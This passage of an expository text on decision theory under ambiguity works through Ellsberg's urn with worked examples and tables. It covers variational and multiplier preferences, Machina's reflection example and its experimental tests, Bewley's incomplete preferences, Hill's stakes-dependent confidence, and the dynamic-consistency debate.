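The rule takes the minimum, over all priors, of expected utility plus a penalty c(P). The penalty can be anything from zero to infinity and is zero for at least one prior. A prior with a positive penalty determines an act's value only if the expected utility under it is low enough to offset the penalty. Machina and Siniscalchi describe the rule as a game against a malevolent Nature. Soares's Paranoid Perry believed in the same opponent, but here it incurs a penalty for the prior it chooses.

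The maxmin rule is a special case in which the penalty is zero for every prior in the set C and infinite for every other prior. If the penalty is zero for only one prior and infinite for all others, the rule is expected utility.

Suppose an agent trusts the count of red balls in Ellsberg's urn completely, so any prior with a different probability of red has an infinite penalty. A prior that gives black probability q has a penalty of 3 × (q − 1/3)². The value of a bet is the lowest sum of expected utility and penalty. For Black, this is 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, at q = 1/6, while Red is worth 1/3. For Red-or-Yellow, it is 7/12, at q = 1/2, while Black-or-Yellow is worth 2/3. She therefore has Ellsberg's preferences, even though no mixture of black and yellow balls is excluded.

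Her caution also depends on the stakes. If the prize for Black has a utility of 1.2 and the prize for Red a utility of 1, Black is worth 0.28 and Red 0.333, so she takes Red. If both prizes are half as good, Black is worth 0.17 and Red 0.167, so she takes Black. A maxmin agent cannot switch like this, because certainty-independence requires the value of every bet to halve when its payoffs do. Maccheroni and colleagues weaken that axiom so that it covers only the addition of a constant. Adding 0.5 to the utility of every payoff must still add exactly 0.5 to the value of an act, so the rule cannot describe somebody who worries less about unknown odds as she gets richer. Machina and Siniscalchi also discuss a model by Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro that keeps the requirement about scaling and drops the one about adding a constant.

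### Relative entropy and the exponential formula

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already proposed a particular cost in 2001, for people who work with a model that they do not fully trust. The agent has a reference model Q, which is her best guess, and the cost of any other prior is

c(P) = θ × R(P‖Q), where R(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log(P(s)/Q(s))

R is the relative entropy of P from Q, and log is the natural logarithm. R is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under Q. The number θ is positive and measures how much she trusts Q. As θ increases without bound, her valuation of each act approaches its expected utility under Q, and as θ falls towards zero, it approaches the utility of the act's worst outcome among the states with positive probability under Q.

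Relative entropy is a reasonable measure of distance because it reflects how easily data can distinguish two models. Suppose Q says that a coin is fair, but it actually lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The relative entropy is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. After 100 tosses, the data will typically be about e^(100 × 0.020), or roughly 7, times as likely under the true model as under Q, which is only modest evidence. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the relative entropy is 0.368, and ten tosses are typically enough for a factor of about 40. An agent with this penalty therefore takes a model seriously if she could easily have mistaken it for Q.

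With this cost, one can solve the minimisation exactly. Write u(s) for the utility that the act gives in state s.

1. Let Z = Σ Q(s) × exp(−u(s)/θ), and let P\*(s) = Q(s) × exp(−u(s)/θ)/Z. Dividing by Z makes P\* a probability distribution. It gives bad states more weight than Q does.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(s) = −θ log Z − θ log(P\*(s)/Q(s)).
3. If we substitute this into E_P[u] + θR(P‖Q), the terms in Q cancel and leave −θ log Z + θR(P‖P\*).
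4. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when P = P\*. The minimum is therefore −θ log Z.

The value of an act is then

V(f) = −θ log E_Q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]

This value rises whenever E_Q[−exp(−u(f)/θ)] rises, so the two rank all acts in the same order. The latter is an ordinary expected utility with prior Q and utility function −exp(−u/θ). An agent who imagines a hostile opponent choosing among all possible models therefore makes the same choices as one who believes Q and is somewhat more risk averse.

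### Which uncertainty the penalty covers

That equivalence holds if the agent puts all her uncertainty under Q, so she cannot then have Ellsberg's preferences, whatever Q and θ are. If Q gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and θ = 1, Red and Black are both worth −log(1/3 × e⁻¹ + 2/3) = 0.237. This is less than 1/3, the expected utility of either bet under Q, so she is cautious, but equally cautious about both. When she evaluates Red, the worst-case model P\* reduces the probability of red to 0.155, even though she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The penalty does not distinguish this known proportion from the unknown split between black and yellow.

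The agent can instead use the known odds first and apply the penalty only to what she doesn't know. As in the smooth model, the states are then the possible mixtures in the urn, and a bet's utility in each state is its chance of winning. If 0 and 60 black balls are equally likely under Q, Red is worth 1/3 and Black is worth −log(½ + ½ × e^(−2/3)) = 0.279.

| Bet | All uncertainty under Q | Known odds averaged first |
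|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Red-or-Yellow | 0.547 | 0.612 |
| Black-or-Yellow | 0.547 | 0.667 |

The right-hand column has Ellsberg's pattern. The smooth model also gives it when φ is exponential with α = 1/θ and the second-order probability equals Q, because the two formulas then rank bets identically.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows exactly how Hansen and Sargent's rule relates to expected utility. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler, he allows acts to pay lotteries with known odds. For acts that give a definite prize in every state, the rule matches expected utility with the utility function −exp(−u/θ), so choices among these acts cannot distinguish the two theories. For acts that give the same lottery in every state, the rule also matches expected utility, but with the utility function u. The agent is therefore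 more averse to uncertainty about the state than to known odds, and she makes Ellsberg's choices when she has to compare the two.

Strzalecki also proves that Hansen and Sargent's rule is the only variational rule that satisfies the sure-thing principle across states, assuming a technical continuity condition and that at least three separate events matter to the agent. In outline, an agent who satisfies the sure-thing principle values acts by an average of φ(u(f)) under one prior, for some function φ. If she is also variational, adding the same constant to all the utilities of two acts does not change how she ranks them, so φ(x + k) must be a rescaled version of φ(x) for every k. Only straight lines and exponentials have this property. The square root from the smooth model example therefore does not belong to a variational rule, and the quadratic penalty in the earlier example does not correspond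 to any φ.

So the claim that one scalar utility suffices is correct for this rule, but it depends on what counts as a state. If the states are colours and known odds are not treated separately, −exp(−u/θ) is a utility for prizes and the agent's preferences have an ordinary expected-utility representation. If the states are mixtures, it is a utility for chances of prizes, as φ is in the smooth model. The formula does not determine which description is right, so someone has to decide which odds the agent trusts.

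This decision matters more when the stakes are high. If all uncertainty is under Q and θ = 1, Red can never be worth more than −log(2/3) = 0.405, however large the prize, because the imagined opponent can always choose a model with no red balls for a relative entropy penalty of only 0.405. Such an agent would turn down a known one-in-three chance of an enormous prize for a sure utility of 0.41. If she averages the known odds first, Red is always worth a third of the prize's utility.

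One can estimate θ by asking someone about bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds. Suppose she thinks the two colours in an urn of unknown mixture are equally likely, and she values a bet on either colour as much as a known 0.45 chance of winning. With utility 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, her θ is about 2.5. If she values the bet only as much as a known 0.38 chance, her θ is 1. In Strzalecki's version, the price she puts on a bet with known odds gives the curvature of u, and the price she puts on a bet on the unknown urn then gives θ. Economists usually choose θ to fit macroeconomic data, and he suggests comparing their values with estimates from individual choices. That comparison requires bets with known odds, because without them distrust of the model can't be distinguished from ordinary risk aversion.

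### Machina's reflection example

Ellsberg's bets have only two outcomes, a win and a loss. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, argued that bets with more outcomes can pose the same problem for Choquet expected utility as Ellsberg's posed for Savage's theory. His best-known example is the reflection example. L’Haridon and Placido (2010), in *Betting on Machina’s reflection example*, used the following version in an experiment. An urn contains 20 balls. Ten are red or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the other ten are black or green in an unknown proportion.

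| | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | €0 | €50 | €25 | €25 |
| Bet 2 | €0 | €25 | €50 | €25 |
| Bet 3 | €25 | €50 | €25 | €0 |
| Bet 4 | €25 | €25 | €50 | €0 |

You choose between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4. Bet 1 has a known one-half chance of paying exactly €25, from the black and green balls, whereas bet 2's chance of paying that amount could be anything from 0 to 1. That may be a reason to prefer bet 1. But swapping red with green and yellow with black turns bet 1 into bet 4 and bet 2 into bet 3. You have the same information about both halves of the urn, so if you prefer bet 1 to bet 2, you should also prefer bet 4 to bet 3.

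Choquet expected utility does not allow this. Bets 1 and 2 both pay at least €25 unless the ball is red, and they differ only in whether yellow or black pays €50. An agent who follows the theory therefore prefers bet 1 exactly when yellow has a higher capacity than black. The same comparison determines her choice between bets 3 and 4, so she must prefer bet 3 whenever she prefers bet 1. If she also treats the two halves of the urn alike, she must be indifferent in both choices. Expected utility has the same implication.

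Aurélien Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido then showed that examples of this kind also conflict with the standard versions of several other theories, which Machina and Siniscalchi list as maxmin expected utility, variational preferences and the smooth model with a concave φ. Suppose €50 has a utility of 1 and €25 a utility of ½, and call the unknown probabilities of yellow and black y and b. The expected utilities are y + ¼ for bet 1, b + ¼ for bet 4, and ½y + ½b + ¼ for bet 2. The value for bet 2 is therefore always halfway between the other two. An agent who treats the two halves alike is indifferent between bets 1 and 4, and if she also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, she must like bet 2 at least as much as either of them. She cannot strictly prefer bet 1 to bet 2 under any of the three theories.

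Suppose an agent follows Hansen and Sargent's rule with θ = 1 and averages the known odds first. Under Q, each half of the urn is independently all one colour or all the other, with equal probability. Bet 1 is then worth 0.469 and bet 2 is worth 0.484. She prefers bet 2 because it spreads her exposure over two unknown proportions, which is also why a smooth agent likes to toss a coin between bets on two independent urns. A maxmin agent who considers every mixture possible values both bets at ¼.

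### What people chose

L'Haridon and Placido gave 94 students in Paris these choices and a second set with the same symmetry but a top prize of €75. They asked about each set twice, swapping payoffs between colours the second time. The students could not answer that they were indifferent. The table gives each €75 bet the same number as the bet it corresponds to.

| Payoffs | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
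|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11 | 44 | 15 | 24 |
| As above, colours swapped | 10 | 43 | 13 | 28 |
| Top prize of €75 | 8 | 47 | 6 | 33 |
| Top prize of €75, colours swapped | 4 | 54 | 7 | 29 |

Between 72 and 88 per cent of the students chose either bets 1 and 4 or bets 2 and 3, which Choquet expected utility rules out as strict preferences. On average, half of the students chose bets 1 and 4, which the other three theories also rule out for anyone who treats the two halves alike. About 30 per cent chose bets 2 and 3, as a smooth agent would.

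Since the students had to choose, indifferent students choosing at random would have produced these two patterns half the time. The observed rates are significantly higher. But indifferent students might have habitually broken ties in favour of the known half-chance, so L'Haridon and Placido ran another session with 42 students who could declare indifference. Only two did so throughout, and the rates of reversal were between 69 and 83 per cent. However, students in that session had no particular incentive to declare indifference. A more convincing test would be to add a euro or two to bet 2 and see whether people still choose bet 1.

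The display of the bets may also have contributed. It combined colours that paid the same amount, so for bet 1 a student saw a single entry of €25 for black or green. This made the known half-chance easy to notice and hid the fact that green pays €25 in both bets. L'Haridon and Placido suggest that most of the violations come from this. They also cite an experiment by Hein Fennema and Peter Wakker in which only 25 per cent of subjects violated a similar condition.

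Even if the common pattern is robust, it does not conflict with the existence of a ranking index. Let d be the difference in utility between red and yellow, and e the difference between black and green, both counted as positive. With utilities between 0 and 1, let

V = average utility of the four colours − d(2 − d)/8 − e(2 − e)/8

Bets 1 and 4 are then worth 0.375, and bets 2 and 3 are worth 0.3125. The formula is continuous, gives t for a sure utility of t, and never falls when an outcome improves, so V is also the certainty equivalent. The penalty for one large difference is smaller than the total penalty for two differences half as big, so the agent prefers to have all her exposure in one half of the urn. This preference violates uncertainty aversion, although she still prefers a known chance of one half to a bet on yellow or black. The formula is a case of vector expected utility (VEU),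 a model that starts from the expected utility under one prior and adjusts it for exposure to particular unknowns. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi developed the model. *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2008) uses the reflection example to distinguish it from competing models.

Another of Machina's examples uses three balls, one red and two that are each black or white. The prizes are $0, $100 and a sum $c that the agent finds as good as a fair coin toss between the other two, so their utilities are 0, 1 and ½. One bet pays $0 on black, $c on white and $100 on red. The other pays $0 on red, $c on black and $100 on white. If white has probability w, both bets have an expected utility of 1/3 + w/2, so any rule that depends only on the expected utility for each possible mix of balls makes the agent indifferent. *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion* points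 out that four models predict this indifference. Yet the unknown proportion affects whether the agent gets $0 or $c in the first bet, and whether she gets $c or $100 in the second. Machina and Siniscalchi think people may mind the uncertainty less in the second bet, where it concerns the better outcomes.

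## Confidence and value left as separate measures

The maxmin, smooth and variational rules all combine an act's value and the agent's confidence in the odds into one number. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), Bewley proposed a rule that does not. The agent has a set of priors and prefers act f to act g only if f has a higher expected utility under every prior. If the priors disagree, she considers the acts incomparable, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

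Suppose a decision maker considers only mixtures with 24 to 36 black balls plausible in Ellsberg's urn. A bet's expected utility changes linearly with the number of black balls, so to compare two bets she only has to compare their expected utilities at 24 and at 36 black balls.

| Bet | Expected utility with 24 black balls | Expected utility with 36 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
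| Black | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| Red-or-Yellow | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Black-or-Yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Red is better than Black at one end of the range of priors and worse at the other, so the two bets are incomparable. Red-or-Yellow and Black-or-Yellow are also incomparable, because the prize on yellow cancels under each prior. This unanimity rule therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle but gives up completeness, while the maxmin rule is complete but violates the sure-thing principle. The unanimity rule also fails to predict Ellsberg's pattern. Bewley concedes that his theory leaves both choices open, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict it, and he counts this in favour of the maxmin rule.

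Bewley's representation theorem keeps the independence axiom for all acts, along with transitivity, continuity and the requirement that more utility is better. The proof starts with the difference between two acts, which is a list of how much more utility one act gives than the other in each state. Independence implies that only this list matters. If a list is an improvement, so is any positive multiple of it, and so is the sum of two improvements. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, and one can describe an open convex cone as the region where certain weighted sums are all positive. More utility is always an improvement, so the weights cannot be negative. When scaled to add up to one, the weights are the priors in the set that represents the preferences. Bewley credits the mathematics to earlier work by Robert Aumann and several statisticians.

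### Why the unanimity rule has no ranking index

A ranking index makes every pair of acts comparable, because any two numbers can be compared. Giving incomparable acts the same number does not solve this problem, as adding a small bonus to one of them shows. Let Red-plus be a bet that gives 0.01 more utility than Red whichever ball is drawn, and suppose V is an index in which a higher number means the act is preferred.

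1. Red-plus is better than Red under every prior, so V(Red-plus) > V(Red).
2. The agent prefers neither Red nor Black, so V(Red) = V(Black).
3. Red-plus has an expected utility of 0.343, which is still between 0.267 and 0.400, so she prefers neither Red-plus nor Black, and V(Red-plus) = V(Black).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give V(Red-plus) = V(Red), which contradicts step 1.

Any bonus up to 1/15 leads to the same contradiction. If she were indifferent between Red and Black, any bonus, however small, would determine her choice.

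Numbers can still give partial information about her preferences. Aumann studied functions that assign f a higher number than g whenever the agent prefers f to g, without requiring the converse. Expected utility calculated as if there were 30 black balls is one such function. But it assigns 0.343 to Red-plus and 0.333 to Black, even though she does not prefer Red-plus to Black. Describing her preferences among bets on this urn exactly requires both columns of the table. With more unknown colours, it would generally require more than two numbers.

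### When confidence always comes first

An agent can also lack a ranking index even though she can compare every pair of bets. Suppose she measures confidence in a bet by how narrow its range of possible chances is. The range is 0 wide for Red and 2/15 wide for Black. She always prefers the bet with the narrower range, however small the difference, and compares midpoints only if the widths are equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

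Suppose that, for every width between 0 and ½, the available bets include two of that width with different midpoints. An index would then have to leave a gap between the numbers it assigns to each pair, and no two gaps could overlap. As with the agent who uses confidence only to break ties, there are too many gaps to fit on the number line.

Taken literally, these preferences are absurd, because the agent prefers a certain loss to Red-or-Yellow, which has at least a 0.6 chance of winning, just because the certain loss has a probability range of width 0. Her preferences violate monotonicity as well as continuity.

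If there are only a few levels of confidence, a single index can represent preferences that always put confidence first, though this doesn't make the preferences more sensible. Traeger (2011), in *Subjective Risk, Confidence, and Ambiguity*, mentions that the UN's climate panel asked contributors to its 2001 report to sort their estimates into three categories of confidence. If we number the categories from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest) and measure value from 0 to 1, the category plus half the value is such an index.

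Traeger's own model also attaches a label to each probability, such as "high frequency observation" or "wild guess", but it lets the agent trade confidence against value. The agent has a separate attitude to risk for each label. In a simplified version, she might average utilities directly for well-observed frequencies, but for guesses average their square roots and square the result. An even chance of utility 1 or 0 is then worth 0.5 if it is well observed and 0.25 if it is a guess. So confidence can be a separate input while each option still gets a single number.

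### Choosing between incomparable options

Bewley argues that preferences need not explain every choice. An agent who prefers one option should act on that preference, but her choosing an option does not imply that she prefers it. This is his reply to an objection he raises himself, that there seems to be no room for incomparability because someone who has to choose between Red and Black will take one of them, and either will or will not switch for a small bribe.

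Most of his theory's testable predictions come from a further assumption, inertia, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. If she holds a ticket for Red, she will not exchange it for Black, or vice versa. If she were willing to swap incomparable tickets, she could exchange Red-plus for Black and then Black for Red, and end up with a bet that is worse than her first one under every prior.

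Inertia also distinguishes Bewley's theory from the maxmin rule. With the range of 24 to 36 black balls, an agent of either kind who does not own a ticket for Black will pay less than 0.267 for it, in units of utility. A maxmin agent who owns the ticket will sell it for anything above 0.267, but Bewley's agent will want more than 0.400. Bewley cites an experiment by Einhorn and Hogarth that tends to confirm such gaps in the prices of insurance against events of vague probability, although he grants that the gaps have other explanations.

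Bewley claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. One of his examples shows that even this depends on how the agent plans. Someone will have an income of 3 or 5 later, and the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. If she ignores the possibility of being offered insurance, she may reasonably borrow 2 now. Suppose an insurer later offers her two units in the bad case for every unit she gives up in the good case. Buying is not better under every prior, so she refuses. But however unlikely the offer was, she would have done better under every prior to borrow slightly more at the start and plan to buy a little insurance if it became available. Bewley answers that nobody can plan for everything, so a sensible person may keep to an incomplete plan until she sees a clear improvement.

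The agent may have no status quo to keep. It may then seem harmless to pick any option that no other option beats under every prior. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, challenges this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each demand exclusive worship. The utilities are as follows:

| | The god of the chosen faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
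|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

If the agent rules out no prior, each faith is incomparable with a secular life. Suppose there are 25 faiths and she picks one at random. If a god exists, her expected utility is 1/25 × 9 + 24/25 × (−11) = −10.2, which is worse than the −10 she would get from a secular life. If no god exists, she gets −1 instead of the 0 from a secular life. Picking a faith at random is therefore worse than a secular life in every case. She has no more reason to follow one faith than another, so Nehring thinks she cannot defend following any of them and should choose a secular life.

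The argument depends on the other faiths being available. Nehring concludes that a rational choice among incomparable options can depend on the menu and may violate the usual conditions for consistent choice. A ranking index could not describe such choices, because it orders two options the same way whatever else is available.

### Completing the ranking

An agent can also treat her incomplete preferences as a first draft and complete them when she has to choose. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study an agent with two rankings. The objective ranking contains the preferences that she can convince others are right, and it may be incomplete. The subjective ranking contains the preferences that others cannot convince her are wrong, and it is complete. Two conditions connect them:

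- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a given constant act, the constant act is subjectively at least as good as the uncertain one.

They assume that both rankings are transitive, monotonic and continuous, and that the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The objective ranking must also satisfy independence and be complete for constant acts, and the subjective one must satisfy certainty-independence. Given all this, Consistency and Caution hold exactly when one utility function u and one closed, convex set C represent both rankings:

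- f is objectively at least as good as g if and only if E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.
- f is subjectively at least as good as g if and only if the lowest value of E_P[u(f)] over C is at least the lowest value of E_P[u(g)].

The first line is a version of Bewley's rule for weak preferences, and the second is the maxmin rule. Caution implies uncertainty aversion, so the theorem does not assume it separately.

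The reason is easiest to see with a slightly stronger form of Caution, under which the agent strictly prefers a constant act to f whenever f is not objectively at least as good. Let m be the lowest expected utility of f over C, and let c be the sure utility that is subjectively as good as f. If c were higher than m, f would not be objectively at least as good as c, so she would strictly prefer c to f. If c were lower than m, f would be objectively at least as good as a sure m, so by Consistency she would strictly prefer f to c. Both cases contradict her indifference between f and c, so c = m.

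In the urn example, this agent cannot show that Black is at least as good as a sure 0.3, so she takes the sure 0.3. Her subjective ranking has Ellsberg's pattern and a ranking index, while her objective ranking has neither. The index does not distinguish preferences she can justify from ones she has only because of Caution. It is 0.333 for Red, 0.3 for the sure outcome and 0.267 for Black. These values imply three preferences, but she can justify only the one for Red over the sure 0.3.

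Consistency is hard to reject, but Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as much more demanding. Without Caution, the subjective ranking could be maxmin over a smaller set inside C. It could even be expected utility under one prior from C, such as the one with 30 black balls, in which case the agent would be indifferent between Red and Black. The theorem therefore explains how a maxmin agent could arise from one with incomplete preferences, but it gives people who don't already favour certainty no reason to complete their preferences this way.

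### Letting the stakes determine the set

Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule use the same set of priors however much is at stake. Hill (2013) argues in *Confidence and decision* that a more important decision should require more confidence in the beliefs behind it. In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree about the probability that the fumes will reach the fields, but the governor thinks that "at most 1 in 100,000" represents their views fairly well, and he approves the factory. After the project falls through, somebody proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same site. The pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the possible benefits and harms are both a thousand times larger, so the governor no longer trusts the estimate enough to rely on it.

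Hill gives a stylised version with an urn of a million balls, where a red ball stands for the harm. The governor knows that at least one ball and at most 10,000 balls are red, and his advisers estimate that there are at most ten. If utility is proportional to money, the projects have these expected values:

| | Gain if no harm occurs | Loss if harm occurs | Expected value with 10 red balls | Expected value with 10,000 red balls |
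|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $10,000 | $1 million | $9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Modified crops | $10 million | $1 billion | $9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

If the governor relies on the advisers' estimate only for the factory, he approves the factory and refuses the crops. Certainty-independence rules out this pair of choices for a maxmin agent with a fixed set of priors.

Hill's model has three parts. The utility function is the usual one. The confidence ranking is a nested family of sets of priors, in which larger sets correspond to higher levels of confidence. The agent holds a belief with a given level of confidence if it is true under every prior in the corresponding set. The governor is certain that at most 10,000 balls are red, but he is only moderately confident that at most ten are. Finally, the cautiousness coefficient is a function D that assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes,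 with larger sets for higher stakes. In the version that Hill studies most closely, the stakes depend on the worst outcome an act could have, and the value of an act is

V(f) = min over P in D(f) of E_P[u(f)]

where D(f) is the set for the stakes of f.

The nested sets of priors can come from ordinary statistics. If data put the failure rate of a reactor component between 0.0002 and 0.0005 with 95 per cent confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 with 99 per cent, each interval corresponds to a set of priors. A planner could use the narrower interval for a smelting plant and the wider one for a nuclear plant. This partly answers the complaint that any boundary around the plausible priors is arbitrary, because the planner need not draw just one. She still has to judge how much confidence each decision requires.

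The corresponding axiom weakens certainty-independence so that it holds in only one direction. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and the agent prefers a sure loss of $12.50 to a bet that loses $50 if some event happens. She must then prefer a sure loss of $250 to a bet that loses $1,000 if the same event happens. But she may prefer the sure loss of $250 to the $1,000 bet and still choose the $50 bet over a sure loss of $12.50.

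In this version of the model, V is a ranking index, so the governor's preferences among all acts can be represented by assigning one number to each act. The confidence ranking is an ordering of the sets, not a number, and it doesn't require numerical degrees of confidence. The same two ingredients also work with the unanimity rule. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill describes a version in which the agent prefers f to g if f has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set that the choice between them calls for. In general, this version has no ranking index. Allowing the modified crops and refusing permission are incomparable, so a governor with Bewley's inertia still refuses.

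Models other than Hill's can also represent caution that grows with the stakes. A variational agent would make the governor's choices if the penalty rose steadily from nothing at 10 red balls to a utility worth $50,000 at 10,000 red balls. The factory would still be worth about $9,990, and the crops would be worth −$50,000. But Hill adds that the governor might ignore his advisers completely in every decision where he could lose more than $10 million, and he shows that an ambiguity-averse agent who follows the smooth model cannot have all of these preferences. He also considers his model easier to apply, because the agent does not have to put numbers on penalties or second-order probabilities.

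One difficulty for the model is that its results depend on how a decision is divided. A thousand bets like the factory, all on the same draw, add up to exactly the bet on the modified crops. A governor who looked at each small bet separately would accept them all and end up with the bet he had refused. To avoid this, he would have to assess the combined stakes of everything that depends on the draw, and these are harder to define than the worst outcome of one act.

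### Whether stakes should affect beliefs

The objection is that the model mixes belief with taste. The governor seems to treat the same event as unlikely when he considers the factory and as a thousand times more likely when he considers the crops. His potential losses don't affect where the wind blows, and decision theorists usually insist that beliefs should not depend on what the agent wants.

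Hill answers that the governor's beliefs are the whole confidence ranking, which is the same in both decisions. The stakes affect only how much confidence he requires before he relies on a belief, which is a matter of taste. Hill illustrates this with Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking and are each considering a billion-dollar bet on drawing a black ball from an urn of unknown mixture. Ann considers every chance from 0 to 1, while Bob considers only chances from 0.25 to 0.75. Like Bob, Ann believes the chance is at least 0.25, but she is unwilling to rely on that belief when so much is at stake. For public decisions, Hill suggests that experts should provide the confidence ranking and policy makers should provide the cautiousness coefficient, so that the experts' values do not influence the description of the evidence.

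He supports the distinction with a theorem. For two agents with the same utilities and confidence ranking, the first is at least as ambiguity averse as the second if and only if her cautiousness coefficient gives her a set of probabilities at least as large as the second's at every level of stakes. In the ordinary maxmin model, greater ambiguity aversion also corresponds to a larger set, but that set must also represent the agent's beliefs about the odds.

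Hill's answer rebuts the charge that the governor has inconsistent beliefs, but his method can separate belief from taste only if people's caution varies with the stakes. His theorem derives the confidence ranking from choices, so the ranking contains only sets that the agent uses at some level of stakes. Suppose Ann used the full range for every bet and Bob always used 0.25 to 0.75. Each person's confidence ranking would then contain only one set, and they would have different beliefs in the model even if they agreed about the evidence and differed only in caution.

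## When free information makes the agent change its plan

In most of the examples so far, the agent chooses once and then finds out whether she has won. People usually learn something between one choice and the next. An expected utility maximiser never expects free information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that someone with Ellsberg's preferences can expect free information to make her worse off.

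Suppose a maxmin agent considers every mixture of black and yellow balls possible. Somebody draws a ball and will tell her whether it is yellow. She wins if it is, and otherwise she must bet on red or black. Planning to bet on black gives her Black-or-Yellow, worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red gives her Red-or-Yellow, worth 1/3, so she plans to bet on black.

She then hears that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior in her set by Bayes' rule. If the prior probability of black was q, the chance of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + q). This is 1/3 if the urn holds 60 black balls and 1 if it holds none. The chance of black therefore lies between 0 and 2/3.

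| | Lowest chance of winning with red | Lowest chance of winning with black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news, if yellow also wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After the news that the ball is not yellow | 1/3 | 0 |

She switches to red. Planning to bet on black and then switching is equivalent to holding Red-or-Yellow from the start. If she foresees this, she would rather bet on Black-or-Yellow in advance, and would give up as much as 1/3 of a unit of utility to avoid hearing the free announcement.

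She changes her plan because the prize on yellow was a hedge. If the urn held few black balls, it held many yellow ones, so her overall chance of winning was 2/3 in any case. The announcement removes the hedge, so her chance now depends on the unknown number of black balls.

A different way of updating does not solve the problem. The agent might keep only the priors that made the news most likely, a method that Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993. An urn with 60 black balls could not have produced a yellow one, so she keeps only that mixture. She now gives black a chance of 2/3 and bets on it as planned. But if yellow had been a losing colour, she would have planned to bet on red, because Red is worth 1/3 and Black is worth 0. This method would then make her switch to black.

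Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument covers every method of this kind and uses nothing specific to the maxmin rule. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, she has the same information and the same two bets whether yellow would have won or lost. If only the information and the bets matter, she makes the same choice in both games. But an agent with Ellsberg's preferences planned to bet on black in one game and on red in the other, so she must abandon her plan in at least one.

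The requirements of dynamic consistency and consequentialism conflict here. Dynamic consistency means the agent still wants to carry out her original plan at each later choice. Consequentialism means a later choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what she has forgone or what the news has ruled out.

### A sure loss and a sunk cost

An agent who keeps consequentialism and does not foresee her change of mind can lose money for certain. Suppose she holds a ticket for Red-or-Yellow and pays a fee of 0.01 in utility to exchange it for Black-or-Yellow. She then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins, but her old ticket would also have won, without the fee. If it is not, she pays another 0.01 to exchange black for red. Either way, she ends up with the prize her first ticket would have given her, minus at least 0.01.

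Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a similar example in which such an agent ends up with less in every state than another available option would have given her. Nobody in the debate defends this behaviour as rational.

If the agent always carries out her plan instead, they object that sunk costs influence her. Suppose yellow loses unless she pays a cost beforehand to make it win. At a cost of 0.30, paying and planning on black is worth 0.367, while not paying and planning on red is worth 0.333, so she pays. At a cost of 0.35, she does not pay. When she later hears that the ball is not yellow, she bets on black if she paid and on red if she didn't. Yet the remaining bets are the same in both cases, apart from a cost she can no longer recover, which economics teachers tell students to ignore.

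Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, points out that the cost has no direct effect on the later choice. Someone who got the prize on yellow for free would also bet on black, while someone who never had the option would bet on red, so the difference comes from the prize on yellow. This weakens the comparison with ordinary sunk costs, but the objection remains, because a prize on a ball that nobody drew seems just as irrelevant as money already spent.

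### Two out of three

Siniscalchi argues that a theory can fully have any two of three features, but not all three: generality about attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. The conflict comes from how Savage defined preferences after news. In his definition, an agent prefers f to g given that the ball is not yellow if she prefers f to g beforehand when both give the same outcome on yellow. This makes sense only if it doesn't matter which outcome that is, as the sure-thing principle requires. It does matter with Ellsberg's preferences, because the agent prefers Red to Black if yellow loses and Black to Red if yellow wins.

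The result assumes, as everyone in this debate does, that the agent judges a plan only by the outcome it gives in each state. A theorist can also weaken several features slightly instead of giving up one entirely.

The most popular approach in applied work restricts ambiguity. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that a maxmin agent who updates every prior keeps to her plans if her set of priors is rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of one prior's probability for the news with another prior's probabilities after the news. Ellsberg's set is rectangular if the news is whether the ball is red, but not if the news is whether it is yellow. To make it rectangular in that case, she would have to add priors with as few as 10 or as many as 90 red balls, although she knows there are 30. Black-or-Yellow would then be worth 0 to her, so she would no longer have Ellsberg's preferences.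 Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not leave out ordinary kinds of news because they are a problem for it.
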